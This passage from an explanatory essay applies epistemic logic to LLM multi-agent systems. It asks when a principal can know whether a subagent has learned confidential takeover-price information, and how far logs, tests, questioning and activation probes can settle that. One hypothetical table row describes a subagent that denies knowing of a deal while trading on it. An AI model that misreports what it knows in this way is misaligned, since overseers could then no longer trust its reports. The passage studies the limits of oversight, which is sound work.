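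Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand. In seven, an agent had a fact that a partner needed but shared it too late, and in eight, the agent never made sure that the partner knew. A principal can therefore learn less from a parent agent's silence, even if the parent can see when s opens a file and has a duty to report it, because a language-model parent may notice that s has read a file and fail to mention it.

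Stronger models can do well in simple settings. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave each of two players a profession and asked both to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If only one player knows the other's profession, both should pick the word that fits the profession they both know. Across 14 models and 1,260 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, while most others did so in 20% to 30% of games. But when neither player knew the other's profession, each had to ignore its own, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

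### What "knows" could mean

For an ideal knower, having information, being able to state it and being able to use it are the same thing. For a language model, "s knows q" could mean at least four things:

- q is in s's context, or follows from what is there.
- s's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store q.
- s states q when asked.
- s uses q when it acts.

Any of these can be true without the others, as four versions of subagent s show:

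| What happened to s | In context | In weights | Stated when asked | Used in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has two clues that together imply q, and misses the connection | Yes, by implication | No | No | No |
| The bank trained its language model on emails about the price, and s denies knowing of any deal but favours the target's shares | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It read the price and reports it when asked, but picks shares by a fixed rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
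| It read the price and decided to buy, and a summary then kept the decision but not the reason | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, no log of files or messages would show that s had q, and every other subagent that uses the same language model would also have q. What s states may also depend on the wording of its context. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models claims that conflicted with what their weights stored. They found that presenting the same claim as more or less authoritative affected whether a model followed the context or its weights.

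The rule in the third row is deliberate, but the same pattern can arise by mistake. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) notes that a model with access to information may not use it correctly, and that passing information between agents creates more chances for error.

Juneja and colleagues count an agent as knowing a fact if it has observed the fact or received it in a message. The action model also counts s as knowing everything a perfect reasoner could work out from all that s has ever received. This overstates what s knows, but it is a useful upper limit, provided the starting model includes what the weights store.

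The bank needs different meanings of "knows" for different purposes. To keep the price away from the trading desk, it should count s as knowing q if s's context, weights or accessible files contain or imply q, because s could use q at any time. A complete copy of s's context when it made a trade is not enough to show what influenced the trade. In the last row, the context would contain no price, yet s would be buying because of the price.

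### Repairs to the logic

In *Epistemic Skills* (2024), Liang and Wáng model forgetting as the loss of a skill, which they define broadly enough to include access to records. An agent links two worlds if none of its skills lets it tell them apart, so losing a skill can add links. In the takeover example, access to the price is a skill that lets s tell worlds where q is true from worlds where it is false. When a summary omits the price, s loses this skill, links all four worlds again and no longer knows whether q is true.

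An extended version, *Epistemic Skills Reasoning About Knowledge and Oblivion* (2025), also defines a fact as forgettable for an agent if losing some set of skills would make the agent stop knowing it. Checking the effect of a particular loss takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any loss would have that effect is PSPACE-complete.

This repair gives up perfect recall, but an agent's skills are the same in every world of the model. The principal therefore always knows whether s has forgotten. Nalls and Bjorndahl criticised action models for the same kind of unintended knowledge.

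The method for creating subagents can represent this doubt. A summary is treated as an event that ends s and creates a successor, whose source relation links any two worlds that the summary does not distinguish. The principal was informed after the seen reading. Suppose there are then two possible events, one in which the summary keeps the answer about the price and one in which it drops it. Both can happen at each of the four pairs, which gives eight combinations. The successor knows whether q in only four of them. A principal that cannot see the summary links all eight, so it becomes uninformed. If it wrongly assumes that the summary kept the answer, it is misled. With perfect recall and a fixed set of agents, the preservation result would have ruled out both losses.

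Missed inferences also affect mergers. Crescenzi (2026), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, studies agents that may fail to notice what they themselves do or don't know. In an example with two possible states, Bob knows the actual state if it is the first. If it is the second, he considers both possible and fails to notice that his uncertainty rules out the first. Carol has no information but reasons perfectly. If Bob shares everything he knows, Carol can identify the second state from what he leaves out. The intersection of their relations wrongly implies that they could not work this out together.

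Suppose s always receives an alert if a price has been agreed. It has received none, but has concluded nothing from this. A merged agent with s's context might notice the missing alert and conclude that no price has been agreed. The intersection would then set too low a limit on what m can know. Crescenzi's definition of distributed knowledge includes such inferences. He also proves that in some groups no single member can reproduce all the others' reasoning, so two members have to exchange what they have worked out as well as what they knew at the start.

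Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, add probabilities to a model of what agents know. They propose that a separate program track what each language-model agent knows and block any action whose conditions are not met. Their theory covers agents that share secrets in one-to-one calls. Each agent gives every possible history of calls a positive weight, and knows a statement if these weights give it probability one. The theory can also express that a principal is 99% sure that s has not learned a secret. But it assumes that agents remember everything they observe, and Nasiri and colleagues have not tested the design with real language models.

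In all three approaches, agents still know every logical consequence of what they know.

### Do the results hold for real agents?

If the principal is uninformed in the model, it cannot distinguish at least one situation in which s has learned whether q from another in which s has not. The principal has the same observations in both, so any fixed method for deciding whether s has learned whether q gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. A randomized method may be right by luck, but not reliably. This holds however well the principal reasons, so a real principal with the same observations cannot do better than an ideal one.

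The subagent's weaknesses matter slightly more. Suppose s's software discards the price file before the language model sees it, and the principal knows this. The principal may then be unsure whether s opened the file, but knows that s did not learn the price from it. The argument therefore requires that s could have learned the answer. This condition is easy to meet when the answer is a short sentence in a file, and it does not matter how often s would miss it.

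A finding that the principal is informed is less secure. In the seen reading, the principal concludes that s knows whether q because it saw s open the file. A real subagent may have overlooked the relevant sentence, trusted an older note instead or lost the answer in a summary. The principal would then falsely believe that s knows whether q.

The opposite conclusion, that s does *not* know whether q, is more reliable. If a perfect reasoner could not work out the answer from everything s has received and everything stored in its weights, then s can't either and could only guess. But the principal still has to reach that conclusion itself, and may miss a step or forget an earlier observation.

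| Result in the model | If s is not an ideal knower | If the principal is not an ideal knower |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Still holds, if s could have taken in the answer | Still holds |
| Informed that s knows whether q | May fail | May fail |
| Informed that s does not know whether q | Still holds, if the model includes all of s's sources | May fail |
| Misled into thinking that s does not know | The belief may be true by luck, if s missed the answer | The principal may have formed no belief |

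### Can the principal test the subagent?

A real principal may have evidence that the modeller left out. For example, it could question s or watch whether s behaves as if it knew the price. The argument still holds, because it covers only principals with the same observations, but a finding of "uninformed" means only that the principal cannot tell from the evidence in the model. The modeller can add such a test as another event. If s passes exactly when it knows whether q, the principal becomes informed.

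Real tests are less reliable. A subagent may use information that it does not state, as in the example of the bank that trained its model on emails. The question can also give information away, because s can learn from "Do you know the price of the takeover?" that there may be a takeover. The principal could at least leave s unaffected by questioning a copy of s and then ending the copy.

One could also examine the language model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of two small models as they read stories about people with false beliefs. The probes could separately detect what a character believed and what was true. A similar probe might detect whether s has the price.

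Such a probe might not work outside the task it was trained on. Shih and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that affect whether a model follows its context or its weights. Intervening on a pattern found on the same task closed 57% of the gap between high-authority and low-authority prompts, compared with 9% for a pattern found on a different task. The bank would have to check its probe on its own kind of work, and would need access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models do not normally have.

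### How often would the principal be wrong?

Even an extremely unlikely possibility can keep the principal from knowing something. In the suspected reading, the principal is uninformed both when subagents open the price file half the time and when they open it once in a million runs. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never affects what an agent knows, as long as every weight stays positive. A principal found to be "uninformed" therefore cannot be certain, but it may still rarely be wrong.

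The bank may accept less than certainty. Suppose that 10% of subagents like s read the price, and that a test flags 90% of those that have read it and 5% of those that have not. The chance that s has read the price falls to about 1% if the test does not flag s, and rises to only about 67% if it does. The principal is uninformed in both cases, but the bank would probably treat them very differently.

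These percentages are invented, and the bank would have to measure its own. Published rates are a poor substitute because they vary so much between systems. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex lost about five times as many rules per summary as Claude Opus 4.6. Low rates can also add up. If each of a thousand subagents in a run has a 1% chance of having read the price, on average ten will have read it.
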